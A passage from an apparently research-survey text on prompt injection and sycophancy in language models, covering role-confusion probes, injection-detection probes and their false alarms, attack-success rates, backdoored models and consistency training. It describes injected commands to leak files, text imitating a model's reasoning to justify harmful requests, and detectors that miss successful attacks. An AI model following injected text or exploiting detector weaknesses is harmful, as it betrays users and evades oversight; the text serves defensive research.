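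The relabelled probes withdrew fewer than 8% of their verdicts in every domain. But they were run on each statement alone, without the 100 statements before it, so this result doesn't show whether the models' internal estimates stayed stable in context while their answers changed.

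## Injected instructions in documents and tool outputs

A document can contain instructions as well as claims. An assistant that reads email or browses the web for a user sees text written by many strangers, one of whom may have added a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's files. A prompt injection is an instruction like this, hidden in text that the model should treat only as data. It is indirect when it reaches the model through a tool, such as a web browser or an email reader.

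An injected instruction doesn't have to contain a false claim, so it could change what a model does without changing what the model treats as true. It could also change the model's estimate of the situation the text describes, such as who in an email has which job, or of who is speaking.

Whoever wrote a web page doesn't know what this user wants, so a command on the page should hardly change the model's view of the user's wishes.

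### Decoding who does what

A truth probe needs a statement as input, but Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that extract statements from a model's activations. For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes decode WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

The method starts with a probe for each of four kinds of word: names, countries, foods and occupations. To get a vector for "nurse", the team averaged the activations for that word and subtracted the average for all occupations. For each token, the occupation probe picks the occupation whose vector has the largest dot product with the token's activation. If that product doesn't exceed a threshold, the probe returns nothing.

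This finds the four words but not who has which job. For that, the team used an earlier finding that the activation over a name or an attribute is roughly a sum of two parts:

Z(Greg) = f(Greg) + b_E(0), Z(nurse) = f(nurse) + b_A(0).

Here f encodes the word, and the binding vectors b_E(0) and b_A(0) mark the name and the attribute as belonging together. Laura and "physicist" have their own pair, b_E(1) and b_A(1). If an experimenter swaps the binding vectors of the two names, the model answers as though Greg were the physicist.

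Feng and colleagues then had to find the directions in activation space that hold the binding vectors. They took a passage about two people and their countries and moved the binding vectors to their midpoints, so the model could only guess who lived where. Next they shifted the name's activation in a direction x and the country's in a direction y, and measured F(x, y), the probability of the right answer. F starts at 0.5 and rises only if x and y match the way a pair of binding vectors does.

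The second derivatives of F show which directions match. The 50 strongest of the 5,120 directions were enough to swap the bindings. The method builds its list of facts by comparing activations within those 50 directions and assigning each country, food or occupation to the name with the most similar activation.

### Wrong answers, faithful facts

The model was Tulu-2-13b, a chat version of Llama 2. Each passage gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. The team fitted the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on new template sentences, on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories.

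They also asked the model about each fact directly. The table compares both methods by their Jaccard index, which is the number of facts on both the decoded list and the true list, divided by the number on either. If each list has six facts and they share four, the index is 4/8, or 0.5.

| Passage and condition | Model's answers | Decoded facts |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
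| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, injection | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, injection | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, injection | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The injected sentence came before the passage and told the model to answer the opposite. It made many of the answers wrong but hardly changed the facts that probes decoded from the model's activations, even though it could have altered the activations for all the text after it.

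In the opposite-day conversation, a similar instruction reversed the output of a truth probe on Gemma. The two studies used different models and probes, and the DeepMind team read the activations over the answer, while Feng and colleagues read them over the words of the passage. An instruction may leave the model's representation of the passage intact and change only what the model computes from it.

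Feng and colleagues trained a backdoor, or hidden behaviour, into Tulu so that it answered wrongly when the passage was in Spanish. The accuracy of the decoded facts also fell, from 0.78 to 0.68. The training may have damaged the model's record of the passage, or only made the old probe fit the model less well.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports that as a model trained on coding tasks, the accuracy of a probe fitted before training fell from 86% to 71%, while that of probes refitted during training fell only to 79%.

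Gender bias affected the decoded facts. Feng and colleagues wrote 400 passages that stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female occupations. Both the model's answers and the probe were more accurate when the passage matched the stereotype, though the probe was significantly less biased. Stereotypes seem to influence the model both when it links a job to a gender as it reads and again when it answers.

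These results cover only 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. When a passage described three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Even with two people, the probe recovered all six facts in only 55% of the stories, while direct questioning recovered them in 93%. Tulu is also an old model, and an order to answer the opposite is a mild injection compared with one meant to make an agent leak data.

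The probes decode what the passage states, whether or not it is true. If a document states that Greg lives in Peru, a faithful probe outputs LivesIn(Greg, Peru), even if the model has good evidence that the document is wrong.

### Whether the probe finds more than the output contains

Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a passage faithfully but misreport it. Two 2026 studies found a similar gap without any attack. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested models on matching entities to tasks listed in the prompt. When the model gave the wrong task, a probe identified the right one about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight listed. Steering eight models towards the probe's answer raised their accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points.

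*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gap. In one of its tasks, a probe on the final layer found the correct value in 74% of the cases the model got wrong.

The scores behind a wrong answer may still indicate the right one, as they did for the model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems. Such results therefore don't show that the model's output lacks the information.

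Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this possibility on Pythia-1.4B, a small model, by training one decoder on its final activations and another on its scores for the 25 candidate answers. They detected no advantage for the activations on the 193 test questions that the fully trained model got wrong. But the decoders were right only 14% and 18% of the time, and guessing among the six answers in the prompt would be right 17% of the time, so the test can't settle which source holds more information.

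In a second, more informative comparison, six models tracked the value of a variable through Python programs. The probe recovered the value in many cases where the models got it wrong, but it never did better than the models' own output scores.

Feng and colleagues compared their probes with the model's chosen answers, not with all its output probabilities. If a model consistently names the wrong one of two countries, an observer who knows about the instruction can infer the right one. The facts evidently remain somewhere in the model's computation despite the injection, but it is unclear whether a probe is needed to find them.

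### Who the model takes to be speaking

Chat software tags each piece of text with its source: the operator's system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, or a tool. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and to treat tool outputs as information. If the model represents the source correctly, it can ignore a command on a web page regardless of its wording.

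In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built role probes, which estimate the probability that a model represents a token as coming from each of five sources. In real conversations each source has its own style, so a probe trained on them might learn that users ask questions instead of anything about the tags. To avoid this, the team placed the same passages of ordinary web text under each of the five tags. Since only the tags differed, the probe had to learn their effect on the activations.

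They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, to estimate the probability that each part was reasoning. With the correct tags, this probability averaged 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the replies. The average for the reasoning was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation under user tags. Under user tags, the probe gave only a 2% probability that the reasoning came from the user.

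The last result is the most informative because the user tags gave the model explicit information about the source, and the style of the text still outweighed it. The result for untagged text is less surprising. The probe's five probabilities have to add up to one even when there are no tags, so it makes sense that the source the text resembles gets a high probability. Ye and colleagues think that models represent "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in largely the same way.

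The pattern held across 200 real conversations in four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. When the team put users' messages under tool tags, the probes still attributed them to the user with an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model. The probability for the tool never exceeded 20%.

The probe also identified tokens less strongly as part of the system prompt the later they appeared in the context, and inserting system tags made no difference. This may help explain why instructions in long system prompts become less effective.

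### How role confusion relates to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues tested whether a probe reading predicts what a model does. They had agents summarise web pages that contained an unauthorised command to send a private file elsewhere, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. Before the agent responded, the probe measured how strongly the model registered the command as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest.

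Some of the surrounding text made claims about who was speaking, which might sway a model in some other way. But the readings still predicted success after the team controlled for the claimed source.

Another experiment used text that imitated the model's own reasoning to justify harmful requests. The probe gave this text a 79% probability of being the model's reasoning, more than the 68% it gave the real reasoning. Rewriting the same arguments in a different style lowered the probability to 29% and the success rate of the attacks from 61% to 10%.

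The quality of the argument made little difference. Plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time and absurd ones 60%. In the MisBelief tests, by contrast, better evidence greatly increased GPT-5's belief in false claims. If a model had treated the imitation as outside evidence, it should have noticed that the absurd arguments were bad, so these attacks probably work by changing where the text appears to come from.

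The rewriting may also have changed more than the apparent source, since style affects how familiar or confident a text seems. A more direct test would keep the text fixed and shift the model's activations along the direction that represents a role, as Schouten and colleagues did with the truth of a premise.

### Detecting an attack and falling for it

Ye and colleagues conclude that injections succeed because the model misidentifies who is speaking. Other evidence suggests that models often register an injection and follow it anyway. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from just before the agent began its response to tell whether the latest tool output contained an injection.

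The eight open models ranged in size from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). The probes had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in their training data.

Dong and colleagues then examined 634 turns in which the probe had flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model mentioned the risk in its written reasoning but did nothing to guard against it in its next action. In another 31%, the reasoning never discussed the risk. This is compatible with role confusion, because a model could register that a text contains a suspicious command and still give it the authority of a user's request.

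A detector that spots injected instructions may therefore be poor at detecting whether the model follows them. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five internal signals on two open models, testing each model with 2,000 injected prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's response materially followed the injected instruction, which happened 800 times for Qwen3.6-35B and 569 times for Gemma-4-26B.

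The signals measure different things:

- PIShield is a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- J-Lens translates activations into words that the model might be about to use, and the adapted version looks for words related to attacks.
- The exposure probe is the one from Dong and colleagues.
- The role probe measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system prompt internally.
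- Attention Tracker measures how far certain attention heads have turned from the original task towards the untrusted text.

The table shows how well each signal separated successful and failed attacks from harmless prompts, as an AUC.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-Lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
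| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones. On Gemma, J-Lens did little better than chance on the successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong sign of recognition and is easy for the model to refuse, while a subtler one may influence the response more and look less like an attack.

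Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks in both models. That makes sense if an injection has to redirect attention to work, as persuasion appears to do in multiple-choice questions.

The successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording, length or type, so the internal signals may reflect those differences rather than success itself. The team had adapted each method to a common format, which could favour some methods over others. They also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked.

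BASIS, another 2026 study that Gupta and Tembey describe, supports the same distinction. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly across six models, but among the injected prompts it predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of only 0.71. A probe trained on the attack outcomes reached 0.95.

### Alarms that respond to the wrong thing

Even a probe that seems to detect injections may rely on something else. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes like those of Dong and colleagues on six open models. Both teams used AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a chat service and a travel agency where agents carry out tasks and sometimes encounter injections.

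Kale and Vishwanath first tried to pass the usual test with a simple classifier that didn't look at the model. It used seven numbers, such as the number of messages in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually lengthen the tool output, so a probe could score well by tracking position and length. Testing on held-out attacks can't reveal this if those attacks arrive at the same moments.

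Each attack was compared with three kinds of harmless case at the same point in the same task. The first, a clean twin, was the same moment without the injection. The second, a look-alike, was formatted like an injection but contained a harmless notice. In the third, the tool output contained an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

To correct the probes, the team added clean twins, look-alikes, and other moments from clean conversations to the training data as negative examples. They also added injected requests without special formatting as positive examples. The table shows the median percentage of cases that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

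| Latest tool output | Standard probe, familiar applications | Corrected probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Corrected probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Injected request in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The standard probe partly detected the injection, ranking an attack above its clean counterpart 87% of the time in familiar applications and 90% in new ones. But at the default threshold it flagged almost anything that appeared at the right moment or looked like an instruction. The corrected probe raised far fewer false alarms but missed many of the plain-text attacks in new applications. It also used a slightly different classifier, which accounts for a smaller part of the improvement.

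False alarms waste time and computation when each one triggers a slower check by another model. If 1% of tool outputs carried an attack, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million outputs for a second check in familiar applications, and the corrected probe would send about 74,000. A stricter threshold makes much of the problem harder to see. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the standard probe caught 79% of successful attacks in familiar applications and the corrected probe caught 95%. In new applications, they caught 80% and 82%, respectively.

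Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier on only the words of the latest tool output, much as Garg recommends. It separated attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the corrected probe. The probe was better at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold worked better on new applications. There, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks, while the text classifier caught 38%. An accurate injection probe may therefore be a useful filter even if it reveals little about what the model has recognised.

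### Using the alarm to change what the model does

A false alarm does less harm if it only triggers a reminder. Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning whenever their probe's score passed 0.5, and kept doing so for the next three turns. The table shows results on difficult AgentDojo attacks and, after the slash, the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

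| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 / 65.6 | 34.6 / 92.4 | 44.0 / 70.6 |
| Reminder after every tool output | 18.2 / 68.0 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 15.0 / 66.3 |
| Warning in the reasoning at every turn | 3.6 / 54.3 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 7.0 / 56.0 |
| Warning only when the probe fires | 2.9 / 69.1 | 0.0 / 89.7 | 7.0 / 66.8 |

The warning stopped most of the attacks whether or not a probe controlled it, but using the probe left most ordinary tasks undisturbed. For Qwen3.5-27B, a plain reminder after every tool output worked almost as well and needed no probe.

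The warning's success fits Ye and colleagues' account. The warning appeared where the model's reasoning goes, and the model acted on it despite not having written it. The defence may therefore depend on the same trust that injected text exploits when it imitates the model's reasoning.

### Attack rates in recent models

Recent closed models resist injections much better than most of the open models in these experiments. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts on an indirect-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

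| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt. None of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against it, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 in its system card as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark.

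Injection success rates depend heavily on the setting and on how often the attacker can try. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the reported success rate for a single attempt was 17.8% without extra safeguards, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

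If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure of 78.6% suggests that attempts succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed every time in others. Extra safeguards reduced that figure to 57.1%.

Researchers can't tell from a low rate what the model represents. The model may identify the speaker correctly, or it may have learned to recognise familiar attacks, which Ye and colleagues think is the usual reason. A filter outside the model may also have removed the injection, and Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Role probes could help separate these explanations, but using them requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for Claude or GPT.

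## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Developers can also train a model to be less affected by irrelevant cues, whereas inserting a warning when a probe fires leaves the model unchanged. Most work on this kind of training deals with users' wrong opinions, and it helps to know when in training a model starts to follow them.

### Where the susceptibility comes from

To build a chat assistant, developers first pretrain a base model on a huge body of text. They then train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and train it to favour the better-rated of two replies (preference optimisation). Researchers often attribute sycophancy to this last stage, because raters tend to like agreement.

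Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 saved versions of models from five open families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each letter. From these they computed two quantities that a flip rate mixes together:

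gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

push = gap without the sentence − gap with it.

The gap measures how strongly the model favors its answer, and the push is how far the sentence shifts the log-odds. The model can switch to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. For example, a push of 3 is enough to overcome a gap of 2 but not a gap of 4.

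Post-training made the gap between a model's first and second choice of answer 2 to 20 times as large, without a matching gain in accuracy. A post-trained model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model, even if a user's remark narrows that gap by the same amount in both.

The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of sentences in each base model and the finished models trained from it, on four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same sentence in the pair had the larger effect before and after that training. Some of this effect isn't deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" asserts nothing about the answer but had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work on OLMo-2 in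 which the model began to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens of pretraining.

Models mostly acquire the tendency to give in during a conversation after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Finished models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Preference optimisation can't be the only cause, because in the Tülu 3 family the tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference optimisation. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

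The effect was larger when the user named another answer. Models trained beyond the base stage switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. For several of these models, the switching rate hardly depended on how firmly they had held the answer. Yao and colleagues conclude from this that the models are complying with the user and not updating on evidence. But Bayesian updating could also produce a flat rate. Under Bayes' rule, a remark shifts the log-odds by the same amount however firm the belief is, so a very large shift would overturn loosely and firmly held answers alike. A shift that large would still be far more than an unexplained opinion warrants.

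The finding about base models comes from only three models, because OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Yao and colleagues also note that Genadi and colleagues saw base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon about half of their answers under a similar challenge.

### Consistency training step by step

If a model answers correctly until a user states an opinion, its own answer without the opinion can serve as the training target. This is the idea behind consistency training, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied in two versions. The procedure has four steps:

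1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4".
2. Make a wrapped prompt by putting a cue in front of it: "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Run the original model on the clean prompt and save its answer or its activations.
4. Train the model to reproduce the saved answer or activations when it reads the wrapped prompt.

The output version, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, uses the saved answer. Its loss is the usual one for training on text:

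L_output = − Σ log p_θ(y_t | wrapped prompt, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where θ stands for the weights in training and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the clean answer. If the answer is the single token "B" and the model gives it a probability of 40% after the cue, the loss is 0.92. At 95% it is 0.05.

The activation version never uses the answer. It compares the residual stream h at each layer l and token t:

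L_activation = average over t and l of ‖ h_θ(wrapped) − h_original(clean) ‖².

The clean activations come from the original weights and stay fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the model processes the wrapped prompt. The cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the loss covers only the final run of tokens that both prompts share. This run includes the whole question if the cue comes first, but may include little more than the end-of-prompt marker if the cue comes last.

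Before training a model this way, Irpan and colleagues checked that matching activations would help. They copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. Copying only the layer 20 activations raised the share to 65%.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

The team trained each model on science and reasoning questions with a wrong opinion attached, then tested it on MMLU. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong answer and, after the slash, its accuracy on the same questions without an opinion.

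| Model | Before training | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two versions reduce sycophancy equally well. That holds for the four Gemma models, where the two differ by at most 2.4 points. On Gemini, the activation version reduced sycophancy by less than a point, within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemini also had the least room to improve.

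The output version did much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get the model to comply. On the ClearHarm test set, the jailbreak success rate against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9% with the output version and to 52.2% with the activation version. But the output version also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On a test set of harmless requests that look suspicious, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 73.1% with the output version and 95.2% with the activation version. Using both losses together gave about the same result as the output version alone.

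### Fresh answers and stale ones

A developer could instead train on a fixed set of good answers that people or an older model wrote, but such a set becomes outdated. If the developer changes the rules for how the model should respond, the old answers teach the old rules. If a weaker model wrote the answers, training on them can make a stronger model perform more like the weaker one. Consistency training avoids both problems because the model being trained generates the answers just before training starts.

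The second effect was large in the sycophancy experiment. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it chose the user's wrong answer more often than before. For jailbreaks, the stale answers came from the previous generation of Google models, and the results were mixed. Gemini answered more of the harmless requests after training on them than after the output version (87.5% against 73.1%). Staleness seems to matter mostly when the older model is much weaker.

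Consistency training teaches the model that when a user comments, it should give the same answer it gives without a cue, even if that answer is wrong. The opinions in the training pairs were also always wrong, so ignoring them never made the model's answers worse. The next section covers whether the model still accepts good evidence after this training.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, and for jailbreaks they kept only prompts that the model had refused in their clean form. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the methods it tested reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy. Its explanation is that sycophantic answers were already consistent across prompts, so rewarding consistency reinforced them. Using a clean prompt with no opinion in it should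 reduce this risk, because the model has nothing to agree with.

### Matching attention and inner-layer activations

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two versions that match other parts of the computation. The attention version looks at how each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens:

L_attention = average over layers, heads and tokens of JSD(A_clean, A_wrapped).

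A is the head's attention pattern. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

The inner-layer version looks inside the small neural network that processes each token's vector:

L_inner = average over layers and tokens of [ 1 − cos(u_clean, u_wrapped) ],

where u is the list of activations partway through that network.

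In both versions, the team trained only small additions to the attention weights, so the training had to work by changing what information the attention heads pass along. Attention is a sensible place to intervene if Chen and colleagues are right that particular heads carry the user's opinion to the last token.

The next table shows how much a wrong suggestion increased the rate at which the model chose the suggested answer on MMLU, in percentage points.

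| Model | Before training | Output | Activation | Attention | Inner-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

All three internal versions nearly removed the effect, and accuracy without the suggestion hardly changed. The output version did little in most models, although Irpan and colleagues had found that it worked as well as the activation version on two of the same models. The training settings may explain the difference, since Irpan and colleagues trained the attention weights directly and searched for the best learning rate for each version. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports a rerun of the output version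 in which every learning rate that changed the cue's effect on MMLU also lowered accuracy, though at one of them the loss was negligible.

The improvement carried over poorly to opinions. On a test of how often models agree with users' views on politics, philosophy and research, average agreement fell from 90% to between 78% and 84% after training, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The output version had the lowest average only because Gemma 3 27B's rate fell from 92% to 46%. In the other four models, it lowered agreement by at most five points.

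The jailbreak results also differ from the earlier ones. Averaged over five models, the attention version cut the success rate on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%, while the output version barely changed it, at 36%. However, the attention version raised the rate for one model, Qwen3 4B, from 6% to 27%.

### Longer and stranger cues

Gautam and colleagues then tried four settings in which the cue is more than a sentence before a question. In one, the context contains up to 32 biographical facts about a character, much like Sturgeon and colleagues' examples. In another, an attacker follows a harmful request with the start of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". In a third, the user rejects every answer for 20 turns without giving a reason, and some models start writing replies that read as distressed. The table gives the percentage of replies with the unwanted behaviour.

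| Setting | Before training | Output | Activation | Attention | Inner-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a harmful character's identity, 32 facts | 93 | 0 | 39 | 49 | 0 |
| Extra compliance after a planted opening, Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 0 | 50 | 46 | – |
| Highly frustrated reply at turn 20, open-ended requests | 62 | 0 | 90 | 85 | 89 |

The output version worked best in all three settings. With planted openings, the internal versions have nothing to correct, because the attack comes after the prompt and later text can't change the activations over earlier text. In the rejection setting, the clean prompt is just the original question, so most of the 20-turn conversation has no clean counterpart to match.

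The training pairs for the first setting all used facts about Hitler, but the output version stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 characters. The inner-layer version did too, but when the character was harmless, it also lowered the rating of the model's replies about power and morality from 90 to 60 out of 100. Given what Sturgeon and colleagues found, these changes in behaviour are weak evidence of what the model represents.

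The fourth setting uses models that have learned to misbehave only when a certain system prompt is present. With that prompt restored, three models gave misaligned replies 29% to 40% of the time. Training each model with the output version, on at most 200 of its own replies generated without the prompt, reduced the rate to close to zero.

Training a model to be steady in one setting can make it behave worse in another. After the output version taught a model to stay calm when a user rejects its answers, the model became more likely to play a harmful character if the biographical facts came after the question. The average rating of its replies fell from 78 to 48. Gautam and colleagues also write that this training raised compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%, but their detailed results give those figures as refusal rates, which would be a large improvement. It is unclear which is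 right.

### Training through a sycophancy direction

Consistency training repairs a model that already follows cues. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to stop this tendency from growing. They worked with OLMo 3, which became much more likely to give in to users during preference optimisation. In their test, the model answers an MMLU question and the user replies with something like "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake."

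Nothing in the training data obviously teaches sycophancy. Another model judged fewer than 1% of the examples to be sycophantic, and more of those were among the rejected replies than the preferred ones. However, most of the preferred replies came from Qwen3-32B and most of the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. The suspected cause is that OLMo learns general differences between the two models that don't show up in any single pair of replies. This would explain why removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly.

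Fel and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction v as a difference of means, then added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ · average of [ (∇s · v)(z · v) ]².

z is the activation at one layer, and s is the margin by which the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one. The first factor is how fast s changes as z moves along v, and the second is how far z already lies along v. Their product estimates how much v contributes to the model's preference. The penalty, weighted by λ, allows the model to represent sycophancy but discourages it from preferring a reply on that basis.

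With this penalty, the model gave in about as often as it had before preference optimisation and kept nearly all of the gains on general benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data or adjusting the reward did no better than training with a lower learning rate, which reduces both sycophancy and the benchmark gains.

### Whether training steadies the estimate or only the answer

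The output version rewards the model for giving the right words, regardless of its activations. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses in Gemma 3 4B, the output version moved the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike. The model may have learned to compute its clean answer differently when the prompt is wrapped. The larger distance doesn't show that the model's estimate of the truth became less steady, because it is measured over the whole residual stream, and that estimate is at most a small part of it.

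The activation version comes closer to steadying an internal estimate. If the model represents an answer's truth somewhere in its activations over the question, matching all of those activations should also keep that representation stable. But the match is never perfect, and a small remaining difference could still lie along the truth direction. The attention version only steadies which tokens the model attends to, and the inner-layer version steadies what each layer computes from them. Fel and colleagues' penalty acts on which responses the model favors and doesn't target its estimate of any fact.

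Gautam and colleagues tested questions on which a model trained with the activation version resisted the user but the untrained Gemma 3 4B did not. They copied a single activation, from layer 26 at the last token of the prompt, from the trained model into the untrained one. This restored the right answer 78% of the time. At that token and such a late layer, the activation may already contain the chosen answer, so the result doesn't show whether the training changed any belief.

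Neither team used a truth probe, and no one seems to have measured whether consistency training makes a model's internal estimate more stable. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and the resulting models gave the same verdict every time. A probe fitted before training could still read the internal state behind those verdicts. Training can evidently change a model's answers while leaving much of the underlying information in place.

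*Not One Belief* fits a truth probe on a model's first answer, freezes the probe, and tracks its reading after the user speaks again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer that the model kept. The missing experiment, which would be fairly simple, is to run the same test before and after consistency training. It would show whether a user's remark still shifts the reading once it no longer changes the answer.

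The probe would need refitting after training, because the old one can become inaccurate without anyone noticing. Fel and colleagues found that the AUC of their original sycophancy direction fell from 0.98 to 0.93 during training, while a new probe separated the cases perfectly. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, they trained models directly against a probe's reading. The original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to about 0.6 within 50 updates, but a refitted probe still reached about 0.85.

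## Training a model to tell evidence from pressure

A model that never changed its answers would pass every test of resistance to cues, but nobody could correct it. Developers want selectivity, where a model changes an answer in response to evidence but not in response to pressure alone. To measure selectivity, a researcher has to know whether the model's first answer was right and whether the new text gives a sound reason to change it.

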